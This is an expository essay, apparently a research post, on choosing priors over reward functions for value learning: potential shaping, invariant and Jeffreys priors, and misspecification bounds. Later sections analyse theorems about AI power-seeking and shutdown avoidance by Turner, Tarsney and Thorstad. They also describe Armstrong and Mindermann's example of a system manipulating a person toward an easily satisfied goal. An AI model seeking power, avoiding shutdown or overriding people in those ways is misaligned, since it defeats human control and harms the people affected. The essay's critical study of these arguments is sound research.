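Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which we multiply a reward for each step of delay.

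Suppose γ = 0.9, the station has a potential of 4, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. A traveller who reaches the station gains an extra 3.6. If they leave at the next step, they lose 4, which discounts to 3.6. If they stay forever, they lose 0.4 at every step, which also discounts to a total of 3.6. Skalse (2025) proves in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, a potential Φ lowers the total reward from a starting state s by Φ(s), whatever happens afterwards. Every policy loses the same amount, so their order stays the same.

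Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1). This holds only if the process never ends. If episodes do end, a bonus of 1 per step makes long episodes more attractive.

Potential shaping also accounts for the 100 undetermined rewards in Rawat and Rust's city, since each of its 100 junctions has one free potential.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe another change, called S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a train is on time with probability 80%, and the person gets a reward of 10 if it is on time and 0 if it is late, for an average of 8. A reward function that gives 5 for a punctual train and 20 for a late one also has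 an average of 8, so a person with that reward function would take the train just as often.

They prove that, when β is known, two reward functions produce the same softmax policy exactly when potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. Rescaling changes the policy, because scaling rewards up makes softmax choices more decisive. In the earlier example, someone with β = 0.2 took the express train over the coach 77% of the time. If all their rewards doubled, they would take it 92% of the time. But if we don't know β, we can't distinguish doubled rewards from a doubled β.

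Less detailed evidence rules out fewer reward functions. Skalse proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. If we see only which actions an optimal agent takes, we can't detect any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions optimal.

Someone's comparisons between fragments of journeys provide more information about the rewards, if the answers follow the softmax formula with a known β. A fragment that stops at the station keeps its extra 3.6, so these comparisons reveal the potentials. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data of this kind determine every reward except those for impossible transitions.

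Whether a change is harmless also depends on the environment. Suppose the railway improves and 95% of trains are on time. The train's average reward rises to 9.5 for the ordinary traveller but falls to 5.75 for the lover of delays. If a bus is worth 7 to each of them, both used to prefer the train, but the lover of delays now prefers the bus. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed, a redistribution that was undetectable before can give the actions any average rewards. A learner that merged these two reward functions on the old railway would have lost a distinction that it now needs.

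### Redundant and substantive transformations

A transformation is redundant if it changes only the description of a preference, and substantive if it changes the preference itself. Potential shaping is redundant as long as the discount factor γ stays the same and we care only about whole courses of events. Swapping minutes and dollars is substantive because it turns a preference for saving money into one for saving time. Permuting the states, as Turner and colleagues do to build their orbits, is also substantive.

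No amount of potential shaping turns a reward function for time into one for money. Under the redundant transformations, each preference forms an orbit of its own. Invariance can constrain how a preference's weight is split among its descriptions, but it leaves the weight of each preference free. How we split the weight among shaped copies doesn't affect any decision either, since they all rank policies identically and differ only by a constant. (Rescaled copies are different, because the size of a reward matters when we add it to others.)

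Counting redundant descriptions can still do harm, just as counting near-copies can. A shaped copy is harder to spot, because its rewards can differ from the original's by any amount at every step.

Let r again be the number of dollars that a minute is worth to the person. Multiplying r by 100 is redundant if we are only switching from dollars to cents, since the person's preferences stay the same. But if we still count in dollars, the change is substantive, because it turns someone who would pay 50 cents to save a minute into someone who would pay $50.

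### Invariant measures

If a group of substantive transformations leaves our information unchanged, the prior should be a measure that is invariant under that group, like the Haar measures that Gyenis and Rédei use in their account of Bertrand's paradox. On a finite list of reward functions, an invariant prior gives equal weight to all members of the same orbit.

*Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (Mana, 2016) gives the standard invariant measures for continuous symmetries, including length for shifts along a line, area for rotations of a sphere, and a measure with density 1/r for rescalings of a positive quantity r. A group's Haar measure is unique up to a constant factor, but an invariant prior over the candidates is guaranteed to be unique only if the group can turn every candidate into every other.

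A sphere has a finite area, so dividing by that area gives a uniform probability distribution. Shifts and rescalings don't allow this. Suppose the prior stays the same when we double r, and gives the range from 1 to 2 a probability p. Then the ranges from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and so on without end also have probability p. Their total is infinite if p is above zero, and zero otherwise. The invariant prior is therefore improper, meaning its total is infinite, and it gives no probabilities by itself.

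Evidence can fix this by bounding r on both sides. If the person's choices show that r lies between 1/3 and 3, the prior has a finite total on that range and gives definite probabilities. But if we know only that they once paid an extra $5 to save 15 minutes, so that r is at least 1/3, the total is still infinite, and we have to cut the range off to get probabilities. The probability that r is at most 2 is then 0.53 with a cut-off of $10 a minute, 0.31 with $100, and 0.17 with $10,000.

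Any such cut-off breaks the symmetry that led to the prior. If the prior covers values from one cent to $100 a minute, doubling every r moves it to the range from two cents to $200. This doesn't matter when the evidence confines r to a range well inside the cut-offs, but otherwise the answer depends on where the cut-offs are, which the symmetry doesn't determine.

In the journey planner, no finite number of softmax choices makes the posterior proper. In terms of w, the density 1/r becomes 1/(w(1 − w)), whose integral is infinite near 0 and near 1. Any finite record of softmax choices has positive probability even at w = 0 and w = 1, so multiplying the density by the likelihood leaves the integral infinite.

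With two unknown quantities, invariance may not determine which improper prior to use. Suppose an assistant has to learn the average μ and spread σ of a person's ratings of journeys. If we move the zero of the rating scale and change its unit, (μ, σ) becomes (a + bμ, bσ). The prior that stays the same under this change has density 1/σ². We could instead shift the average by a multiple of the spread and rescale the spread, which gives (μ + aσ, bσ). The prior that stays the same then has density 1/σ. Both densities come from the same group of shifts and rescalings, and they differ because the order of a shift and a rescaling matters. After five normally distributed ratings, the expected value of 1/σ² is 25% higher under the density 1/σ² than under 1/σ.

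Mana sees no reason to prefer either density based on invariance alone, but recommends 1/σ because its results are more consistent. He also cites a theorem that the posteriors from a sequence of proper priors can converge in probability to the invariant posterior only with this density. The theorem is a good reason to choose 1/σ, but it goes beyond symmetry.

### What the exchange rate's symmetries allow

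For the journey planner, suppose again that r lies between 1/3 and 3. Changing dollars to cents is redundant, and the change-of-variables formula converts any prior from one unit to the other. The change of units constrains the prior only if we add Jaynes's premise that we know the same things in both units and so must use the same measure for both. People who would pay $1 to $2 to save a minute then get the same weight as people who would pay $100 to $200. This is a substantive claim about people, and an assistant with information about what a dollar buys has no reason to accept it.

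If the premise holds for every change of unit, the density must be proportional to 1/r. Such a prior is called log-uniform, because it is uniform in the logarithm of r. It gives

P(r ≤ 2) = ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.815.

A uniform density for r stays flat when we count in cents, but it passes only a weaker test, which requires the probabilities within a known range to be the same in every unit. Any power of r passes this test, because a change of unit multiplies the density by a constant that cancels. Swapping minutes and dollars turns a density of r^k into one of r^(−k−2). The two match only when k = −1, so requiring the density to stay the same under the swap as well rules out every other power.

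As before, the swap alone allows infinitely many priors. One is a uniform w, which gives a probability of 0.833 that r is at most 2. For another, we can write the reward as aT + bM and treat the weights (a, b) as a point on a circle of radius 1. The tangent of the point's angle is a/b, which is r. The swap reflects the arc of possible points onto itself, so it also allows a uniform prior over the angle, which gives a probability of 0.847.

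We could also scale each reward function so that the larger of its two weights is 1. The candidates then lie along two sides of a square, and a uniform distribution along those sides gives 0.875.

| Prior | P(r ≤ 2), with r from 1/3 to 3 | Average w, with r from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform logarithm of r | 0.815 | 0.631 |
| Uniform share (a + b = 1) | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| Uniform angle (a² + b² = 1) | 0.847 | 0.620 |
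| Uniform along the square (larger weight = 1) | 0.875 | 0.608 |

While the range runs from 1/3 to 3, all four priors give an average w of 0.5, so the assistant books the same journeys under all of them if we keep every candidate's reward as wT + (1 − w)M. The averages differ once the evidence is no longer symmetric. Suppose the person pays an extra $10 to save 10 minutes, which puts r between 1 and 3. A taxi that saves 10 minutes for an extra $16.50 is worth booking if the average w is above about 0.623, so the assistant books it under the first two priors in the table and declines it under the others. The averages differ only slightly because the range is short.

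### Uniform on which sphere?

With more than two features, the uniform prior on the angle becomes a uniform prior on a sphere in the space of feature weights. This prior is proper and treats all directions in that space alike, but it depends on the units used to measure the features.

If we count money in cents, the same person's weight on money is a hundred times smaller, and their point moves along the circle. A uniform angle in the new units gives r ≤ 2 a probability of 0.937, where r is still in dollars. If we count money in hundreds of dollars, the probability is 0.625. These nearly match the results for a uniform 1/r and a uniform r, the two extremes among the earlier priors. So someone who always uses a uniform angle can get nearly any answer between those extremes by changing the unit of money.

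The dependence comes from the rotations. A rotation by 45 degrees turns someone who cares only about minutes into someone who cares equally about a minute and a dollar. To compare positions along the arc, we have to decide how many dollars count as the same length as one minute, which is close to the question the assistant was trying to answer. If we know that people want to save both time and money, rotations also don't preserve the set of candidates, because some rotations make a weight negative.

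A common way to remove units is to divide each feature by how much it varies among the available options, but the prior then depends on those options. The probability that r is at most 2 is 0.90 if journeys vary twice as much in minutes as in dollars, and 0.76 if they vary twice as much in dollars as in minutes. A new timetable could therefore change the assistant's beliefs about the person before the person has done anything.

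A uniform prior over the whole ball, instead of its surface, also makes some lengths of the weight vector much more probable than others. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, warns that in many dimensions a uniform prior pushes probability away from the origin and towards the boundary. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of the ball's volume with two features, 65% with ten, and 99.5% with fifty. If β is fixed, the length of the weight vector determines how decisively the person chooses, so a prior that seems uninformative about each weight can put nearly all its probability on a narrow range of decisiveness.

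### One representative for each preference

If redundant descriptions cause trouble, we might keep one standard description of each preference and spread the prior evenly over those. Skalse standardises reward functions this way to measure the distance between them. A linear map called a canonicalisation function first removes all differences due to shaping and redistribution. Dividing by a norm, a measure of a reward function's overall size, then removes differences of scale. The result is a point on a surface like a sphere, or the origin if the person is indifferent between all policies.

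We have to remove the shaping before dividing by the size. A person who hardly cares about anything has a tiny reward function, but we can add shaping until it reaches the standard size. Adding the same shaping to the exact opposite of their preferences also reaches that size. If we don't remove the shaping, the two standardised reward functions are almost identical and produce almost the same softmax behaviour, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

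Even with the steps in the right order, there are many ways to standardise a reward function. *STARC* (2023), which introduced the method, allows any canonicalisation function and any norm. One way to canonicalise is to use the state values under any policy as potentials.

A choice among three journeys, A, B and C, shows how this affects a prior. To illustrate his method, Skalse suggests setting one option's reward to 0 and scaling the vector of the other rewards to length 1. If A's reward is set to 0, the rewards of B and C form a point on a circle. A is best only if both are negative, which is true on a quarter of the circle, so a uniform prior on the circle gives A a 1/4 probability of being best and B and C 3/8 each. If we instead shift the three rewards so that they average 0, then scale them to length 1, a uniform prior on the resulting circle gives each journey a probability of 1/3.

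Every preference has exactly one representative on either circle, but equal stretches of one circle correspond to unequal stretches of the other. If the three journeys are interchangeable to us, we have a reason to reject the circle that singles out A. But many uneven distributions on the other circle are also unchanged by permuting the journeys.

Skalse thinks the choice of standard doesn't matter much, because distances under any two standards agree up to constant factors. This is a good defence for his purpose, which is to bound how much reward someone could lose by optimising the wrong reward function. It doesn't extend to priors, because a constant factor can change a probability from 1/4 to 1/3.

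### Jeffreys's rule

The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same probabilities however we describe the candidates. It derives the prior from the model of the data. Let θ be the unknown quantity and x the observation. The Fisher information

I(θ) = E[(∂ log P(x | θ) / ∂θ)²]

measures how sensitively the probabilities of the observations depend on θ, where E averages over the observations that θ would produce. The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to √I(θ). If we describe the candidates by another quantity φ, the chain rule gives

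√I(φ) = √I(θ) |dθ/dφ|,

which is exactly how the change-of-variables formula says a density should change.

For a value learner, the simplest observation is one softmax choice between two options. Let d be the first option's reward minus the second's. The person chooses the first option with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). The derivative of the log-probability is β(1 − p) if they choose it and −βp if they don't, so

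I(d) = pβ²(1 − p)² + (1 − p)β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

Since p(1 − p) = 1/(4 cosh²(βd/2)), the square root is β/(2 cosh(βd/2)). Its total over all values of d is π, so the prior is proper:

P(d) = β / (2π cosh(βd/2)).

The density is highest at d = 0 and falls off on both sides.

Balasubramanian (2008), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability*, argues for this rule on the grounds that we should give equal weight to all distinguishable distributions of data instead of all values of a parameter. With β = 0.2, raising d from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the first option from 50% to 55%, which a long record would reveal. Raising d from 30 to 31 raises it only from 99.75% to 99.80%. The interval from 30 to 31 contains fewer behaviours that we could tell apart, so the Jeffreys prior gives it about a tenth of the weight of the interval from 0 to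 1.

In the journey planner, the rule gives the same probabilities whether we work with w, r or 1/r, provided that each candidate's reward stays the same. But those probabilities depend on which question the assistant is about to ask. Suppose it knows that r is between 1/3 and 3, and β = 0.2. If it asks whether the person would pay an extra $10 to save 10 minutes, the probability that r is at most 2 is 0.841. If it asks about $5 for 15 minutes, the probability is 0.867, and if it asks about $30 for 10 minutes, it is 0.749. These differ even though the person is the same in all three cases and hasn't answered yet. An assistant that plans to ask several questions has to add up their Fisher information before taking the square root, so its prior also depends on questions it may never ask.

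Cousins describes the same effect in physics. If an instrument measures a particle's mass m with errors of constant size, the Jeffreys prior is uniform in m. If the instrument instead measures m² with errors of constant size, the prior is uniform in m², so its density in m is proportional to m. Cousins notes that the statistician Dennis Lindley thought it a mistake to treat such priors as representing ignorance. He adds that José Bernardo, who developed a generalisation of them, agreed that any prior reflects some knowledge. James Berger defends priors of this kind on practical grounds, as the ad hoc method he considers most likely to give a sensible answer for a given amount of effort.

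That defence is weaker when there are several unknowns. For the average and spread of a person's ratings, the Jeffreys rule gives the density 1/σ², which Mana advises against. Bernardo and Berger's generalisation requires us to order the unknowns first.

Berger's defence also assumes that we mainly want to learn from the data the question produces, but a value learner has to act in other situations too. With β = 0.2, the prior puts about 94% probability on the two rewards being within 30 of each other, whatever the options are. This might suit a choice between two trains. But if a household robot used the same β to ask whether its owner cares more about a tidy shelf or about the house not burning down, it would start just as confident that the difference was below 30.

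## Is a uniform prior over rewards neutral about behaviour?

The Jeffreys prior is based on the behaviour that a question could reveal, whereas the more common default, Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior between two limits, is based on the rewards themselves. But each reward function makes some policy optimal, so any prior over rewards is also a prior over policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, argues that this uniform prior favours some policies over others, and proposes a prior that treats them equally.

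A uniform prior over rewards needs bounds, usually −1 and 1, because a flat prior over all real numbers would be improper. Observing the person's behaviour wouldn't fix this, because the set of rewards consistent with that behaviour is also unbounded.

### Two towns

Lazzati and Metelli use an example with two states and two actions in each. We can picture the states as towns. In the first town, a person can stay for another day or move to the second town for good. There, they can spend each day by the river or in the hills.

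There are four rewards, for a day at home, the day of the move, the river and the hills. Each is uniform between −1 and 1, independently of the others, so the possible reward functions fill a four-dimensional cube with a volume of 2⁴ = 16. There are also four policies, since a policy specifies what the person would do in the second town even if they never go there. Weighting the policies equally would give each 1/4.

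Suppose there is almost no discounting. The reward for the day of the move then hardly matters, because it comes once and the others can come every day. Staying, with a preference for the river, is optimal if home ≥ river ≥ hills. The three rewards have six equally probable orders, so this one has probability 1/6. The corresponding volume is 8/3 out of 16, which is 8/6 for the three rewards multiplied by 2 for the unconstrained reward for the move.

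| Policy | Optimal when | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay (would choose the river) | home ≥ river ≥ hills | 1/6 |
| Stay (would choose the hills) | home ≥ hills ≥ river | 1/6 |
| Move, then the river | river is the highest of the three | 1/3 |
| Move, then the hills | hills is the highest of the three | 1/3 |

So before anyone has watched this person, the prior gives a probability of 2/3 that they would be better off moving, only because the second town has two things to do and so two chances at the highest reward. With k things to do there, the probability is k/(k + 1). If someone lists two paths through the same hills as separate actions with independent rewards, the probability rises from 2/3 to 3/4, much as near-copies gain weight on a list of candidates.

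The effect depends on how patient the person is. With discount factor γ, the probability that moving is best is 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters, and each of the four policies has a 1/4 probability of being best.

Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the imbalance disappears on average if the environment is random, with all transition probabilities equally likely. For any two deterministic policies and any environment, swapping the effects of the actions they choose in each state gives an equally probable environment in which each policy has the effects the other had before. But in value learning the transition probabilities are usually known, so this average doesn't apply.

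### Which behaviours should count equally?

Lazzati and Metelli call the uniform prior biased because they think an uninformative prior would make all deterministic policies equally likely. In the two towns, however, two of the four policies look the same to anyone watching from the start, because a person who stays never shows whether they would have preferred the river or the hills. That leaves three visible courses of action: staying, moving to the river, and moving to the hills. The uniform prior over rewards gives each a probability of 1/3. So the prior is biased over policies but neutral over visible behaviour, and we can't decide which to count just from being ignorant about the person.

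Equal weights on policies can also be impossible. In another of their examples, a person can stay in either of two towns or travel to the other at each step, and the reward depends only on the town. Always travelling and always staying put are each optimal only if the towns have equal rewards, which has probability zero under any prior with a density. The other two policies, which head for one town and stay there, share all the probability. This seems logically right to me rather than a fault in the prior, because someone who prefers one town and cares only about where they are has no reason to keep leaving it.

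For softmax behaviour, even the meaning of "equally" is unclear. In a single choice between two options with β = 1, each policy corresponds to a line of reward functions, because only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice. Lazzati and Metelli compare the lengths of these lines inside the square of allowed rewards. Measured along one option's reward, the line for someone who picks each option half the time has length 2, and the line for someone who picks the first option a third of the time has length 2 − ln 2, or about 1.31. Their remedy makes the lengths equal, but a uniform prior over the resulting set of rewards is uniform in the log-odds of choosing the first option, not in the probability. It gives people who choose that option 80–90% of the time twice the weight of people who choose it 50–60% of the time.

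### Limits on values instead of rewards

The remedy describes a reward function by two other sets of numbers. The value V(s) is the total reward that the person can expect from state s onwards if they act as well as possible. The advantage A(s, a) is the change in that total if they take action a first and act as well as possible afterwards, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. If we know which policy is optimal, these numbers determine the reward function:

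r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + A(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Instead of limiting the rewards, Lazzati and Metelli limit the values and advantages, and make all reward functions within those limits equally probable.

The same limits for everyone would not make the policies equal, because converting values and advantages into rewards changes volumes. It multiplies them by D = |det(I − γP)|, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. In the two towns with γ = 0.9, D is 0.01 for the policies that stay and 0.1 for those that move, so the policies that move would get ten times the volume. To cancel this, the limit on V is C₁D^(−1/S), where C₁ is a constant and S is the number of states. That comes to 10C₁ for people who stay and about 3.2C₁ for people who move. With a limit of C₂ on the size of the advantages and n actions in each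 state, every policy has the volume

D × (2C₁D^(−1/S))^S × C₂^(S(n−1)) = (2C₁)^S × C₂^(S(n−1)).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy, so each of the four policies gets 1/4. This would be a strange description of people, because it would mean that those who are better off staying can have three times as much at stake as those who are better off moving.

### A learner that copies

The learner then looks for the policy with the lowest average regret over the feasible set. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best available policy under the same reward function. As before, the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward function, and the new prior makes that average easy to calculate.

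Suppose the person always acts optimally. Their values average to zero, since positive and negative values are equally probable. The advantage of an action they pass over averages −C₂/2. In a state they never visit, each of the n actions is equally likely to be the best one, so its average advantage is −(C₂/2)(n − 1)/n. If we add C₂/2 to every reward and then divide by C₂/2, which doesn't change the ranking of policies, the average reward is

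- 1 for the action that the person takes in a state they visit;
- 0 for the other actions in that state;
- 1/n for every action in a state they never visit.

For a softmax chooser who visits every state, the average reward of an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most common action in that state. If someone takes the train 77% of the time and the coach 23%, the average reward is 0 for the train and about −1.2 for the coach.

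Neither formula contains the transition probabilities, so the learner can estimate these rewards from a record of behaviour without knowing where the actions lead. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the average reward in the original environment still gives a policy that is optimal under the person's true reward function, provided the model of how the person chooses is right.

The omission matters in a new environment. If the person has visited every state, the best policy under the average reward is to repeat their usual action in each state, however much the consequences have changed. Suppose someone always boards the coast train at platform 2, and the railway then swaps the coast and inland platforms. A learner will send them inland if its actions are "board at platform 1" and "board at platform 2", but to the coast if its actions are "take the coast train" and "take the inland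 train".

Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10 × 10 grid in which the new environment reversed the direction of every arrow action. The learner's policy tended to repeat the demonstrated actions in the squares the demonstrator had visited. They acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered the logarithmic reward and found that it could lead to errors in new environments. Those researchers added assumptions to shrink the feasible set, whereas Lazzati and Metelli ask what to do when no further assumptions are available.

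If all policies are equally probable, the best action in one state provides no information about the best action in another. The reward of 1/n for unvisited states reflects this failure to generalise, and the prior that Carnap rejected has the same flaw.

### Equal in one environment, unequal in the next

The equality between policies can also fail when the environment changes. An example with two towns proves this. A person in the first town can take two actions, with rewards x and y, and a person in the second town can take only one, with reward z. At first nobody can travel between the towns. After the change, the action with reward y also moves the person to the second town permanently. With almost no discounting, staying in the first town is now best if x is at least z.

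Suppose the best reward in each town can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and advantages can go down to −2. The prior designed to be neutral makes x and y equally likely to be the better option in the old environment. In the new environment, where the learner has to act, it favours moving and gives staying only a 1/3 chance of being better. In half of the cases y was the better option in the old environment, which puts x up to 2 below it, while nothing lowers z in the same way. The ordinary uniform prior, with each reward between −1 and 1, gives staying and moving a probability of 1/2 each in the new environment.

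Lazzati and Metelli accept that using a different prior for each environment and each model of choice may seem odd. They reply that they use the prior as "a mathematical tool" and don't assume that the person's reward function came from it. The tool helps them find a policy that is less optimistic than one that trusts an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set, and less conservative than one that prepares for the worst reward function in the set.

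Calling the prior a tool answers the complaint that it implies strange things about people who stay. But it also weakens the objection that the usual prior encodes knowledge we don't have. Someone who uses the ordinary cube of rewards can also call it a tool, and the choice between the two then depends on which leads to better decisions. If the weights aren't probabilities, the learner also can't use them to work out whether a question is worth asking.

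### Permuted rewards and power

The preference for the town with more to do resembles the best-known result about permuted reward functions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* considers an agent that can go left into a small room, right into a larger one, or into a state that represents shutdown. The larger room allows every pattern of visits that the smaller one does, but with different states, and it also allows some others.

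If going left is best under an assignment of rewards, then swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right best. The swap can be undone, so different assignments remain different after it. At least as many permutations therefore favour going right as going left. By the same argument, at least as many favour either room as favour shutdown.

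Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best reward the agent can obtain from then on, excluding the reward for its current state. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in the larger room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Real systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument to many other kinds of decision-maker, including some that learn. The argument applies as long as changing their goals can redirect their choices.

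The theorems hold even when rewards aren't uniform or independent, so they are more general than calculations with a cube. But they require a list of the things that can have a reward, and changing that list can change the count.

Suppose an agent first decides whether to switch itself off, and then twice chooses which of two buttons to press. If it is on, a screen shows which button it has just pressed. If it is off, the screen stays blank and the buttons do nothing. Assume that the agent's utility function assigns a different number to each complete outcome, and that any permutation of those numbers is possible.

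| What utility depends on | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Permutations that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the screen shows | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Everything the screen shows and every button pressed | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The last row defines utility over action-observation histories, which are complete records of what the agent does and sees. Under this definition, every history in which the agent is off has a counterpart in which it is on and presses the same buttons, so the preference for staying on disappears. With ten presses instead of two, the three shares are 2/3, 1,024/1,025 and 1/2.

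Hardly any sensible goal would distinguish between sequences of presses on a dead button, but few would distinguish between all 1,024 sequences of screens either. To choose a row of the table, we need to know which differences the agent's goals are likely to depend on, and we can't learn that from the symmetry.

Thorstad exploits this dependence in a thought experiment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. Either we can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same and value them alike. The second is far more plausible, but it implies that the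 number of states is a poor guide to what agents will want.

### What survives without counting

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the claim that depends less on such details. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events and have utility functions over the final outcomes. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, he allows any probability distribution over utility functions that stays the same when we permute the outcomes, excludes no region of possible utilities, and assigns probability zero to complete indifference.

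Tarsney's simplest result is that if one option makes available every lottery over outcomes that another does, and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. This doesn't depend on counting, or even on symmetry between outcomes, because extra lotteries can't lower the best expected utility available. The result applies to survival if an agent that stays on could, by doing nothing, get the same results as one that is shut down. Tarsney grants that this involves some idealisation. It would fail, for example, if the agent cared whether it was switched off or merely idle.

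Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will do in such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the remaining nine equally probable. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12.

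An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other nine, prefers to rule out the bad outcome, because this gives it an expected utility of 1, while promoting a good outcome gives it 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other nine, prefers to promote the good outcome, because this gives it 1/4, while ruling out a bad outcome gives it 1/9. The two kinds of agent belong to different orbits, so symmetry doesn't determine how probable each kind is or which option a random agent is likely to choose.

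Tarsney expects the argument to be more useful for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Under most utility functions, such a chance would be better than most alternatives, unless the alternatives were already very good or seeking power meant giving up a lot. He thinks the argument may have little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out, for example, a quiet private life. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

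Thorstad objects that even a sound result of this kind would fall well short of showing that AI systems will disempower humanity, because an agent can find power useful for its goals without pursuing it at the expense of everything else it values. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Tarsney's simplest result is compatible with this. Robbing the bank would give Thorstad more money, but it would rule out every outcome in which he hasn't robbed anyone, so neither option makes available everything that the other does.

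## How much can a small asymmetry change?

Symmetries between candidate reward functions are rarely exact. For example, an assistant that weights time and money equally may know that slightly more than half of its users pay for the faster train. Suppose the right weights are therefore 0.51 for time and 0.49 for money, but the assistant uses 0.5 for each. This error can reverse the assistant's choice and still leave the person only slightly worse off.

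Suppose a learner must choose between two actions, a and b, and has two opposed candidate reward functions. R₁ gives a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and R₂ gives 0 for a and 1 for b. With equal weights, each action has an expected reward of 0.5, so they tie. If the weight on R₁ rises to 0.51, the expected reward is 0.51 for a and 0.49 for b, so a learner that maximises expected reward picks a every time, whereas at a weight of 0.49 it picks b every time.

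But if the right weight is 0.51 and the learner breaks the tie in favour of b, it loses only 0.02. To see why the loss is small in general, let p be the right weight on R₁, let Vₚ(x) = pR₁(x) + (1 − p)R₂(x) be the expected reward of an action x, and let D(x) = R₁(x) − R₂(x). Suppose b is the action the learner picks with equal weights, and a is the best action at the right weight. The loss is

Vₚ(a) − Vₚ(b) = [V½(a) − V½(b)] + (p − ½)[D(a) − D(b)].

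The first bracket can't be positive, because b is at least as good as a under equal weights. So the loss is at most

|p − ½| × (max D − min D).

In the example, D is 1 for a and −1 for b, so the bound is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, which is exactly what the learner loses.

With more than two candidates, total variation distance replaces |p − ½|. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) states the general result that if two distributions are within ε of each other and utility is bounded by 1, choosing based on the wrong one lowers expected utility by at most 2ε.

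A small asymmetry leaves many choices unchanged. With equal weights, the express train and the coach are tied, so any inequality in the weights decides between those two. But the tram beats both by 1, so the assistant should still book the tram unless the weight on time rises above 0.6 or falls below 0.4.

### A series of decisions

Small losses can grow when one decision affects the next. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study a learner that makes H decisions and sees a reward after each. It uses Thompson sampling, which means that before each decision it draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and does whatever is best under that hypothesis. If its prior is within ε of the right one in total variation, and the average rewards of the actions never differ by more than B, the wrong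 prior costs it at most

2H²εB.

The bound has one factor of H because each decision is another chance for the two priors to lead to different actions, and a second because the rewards may then differ throughout the series. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 for ten decisions. For fifty decisions it is 50, which is the maximum possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss does grow with H².

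Over a very long series, the learner can recover from a poor prior by seeing which actions bring reward. A value learner can't rely on this, because it doesn't see the person's reward, and the person's behaviour may never distinguish between the candidates.

The result also depends on how the learner turns probabilities into actions. Thompson sampling's choices change gradually with the weights. In the tie example, it picks a 50% of the time with equal weights and 51% of the time with the right ones. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast this with a rule that always takes a particular action if there is any probability that it is best. Raising that probability from zero to one in a billion can change everything such a learner does. But Thompson sampling's gradual response lowers its average reward. With the right weights in the tie example, it earns 0.5002 on average, while a learner that always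 picks a earns 0.51.

### When the bound is no comfort

The bound multiplies a small number by the spread of D, which can be very large. If the two candidates differ by a million on each action instead of by 1, the same error of 0.01 can cause a loss of 20,000. The loss can be arbitrarily large if rewards are unbounded.

An unlikely candidate reward function can determine the decision if it offers a large enough reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a system that can leave a person alone or override their behaviour, by manipulation or worse, so that they pursue some other goal. The system assigns a very low probability to the person truly wanting the new goal, but it can choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. Suppose the person's ordinary reward is 10 if the system leaves them alone and 9 if it overrides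 them, and the new goal would yield a million. The system then gains by overriding them if it gives the new goal a probability above about one in a million. Raising that probability from zero to two in a million is therefore enough to make the system override the person instead of leaving them alone.

Errors in the model of behaviour can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the station's potential of 4 did not affect anyone's choices as long as the discount factor was the same throughout. Suppose the traveller's discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes it is 0.91. Under that assumption, potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.91 does not change behaviour, so the learner may return a reward function that includes some. A brief visit to the station then adds 3.64 on arrival and subtracts 4 one step later, which the traveller discounts to 3.6. This leaves a spurious reward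 of 0.04 for passing through the station. With a potential of 4,000, the spurious reward would be 40, which is more than most journeys are worth.

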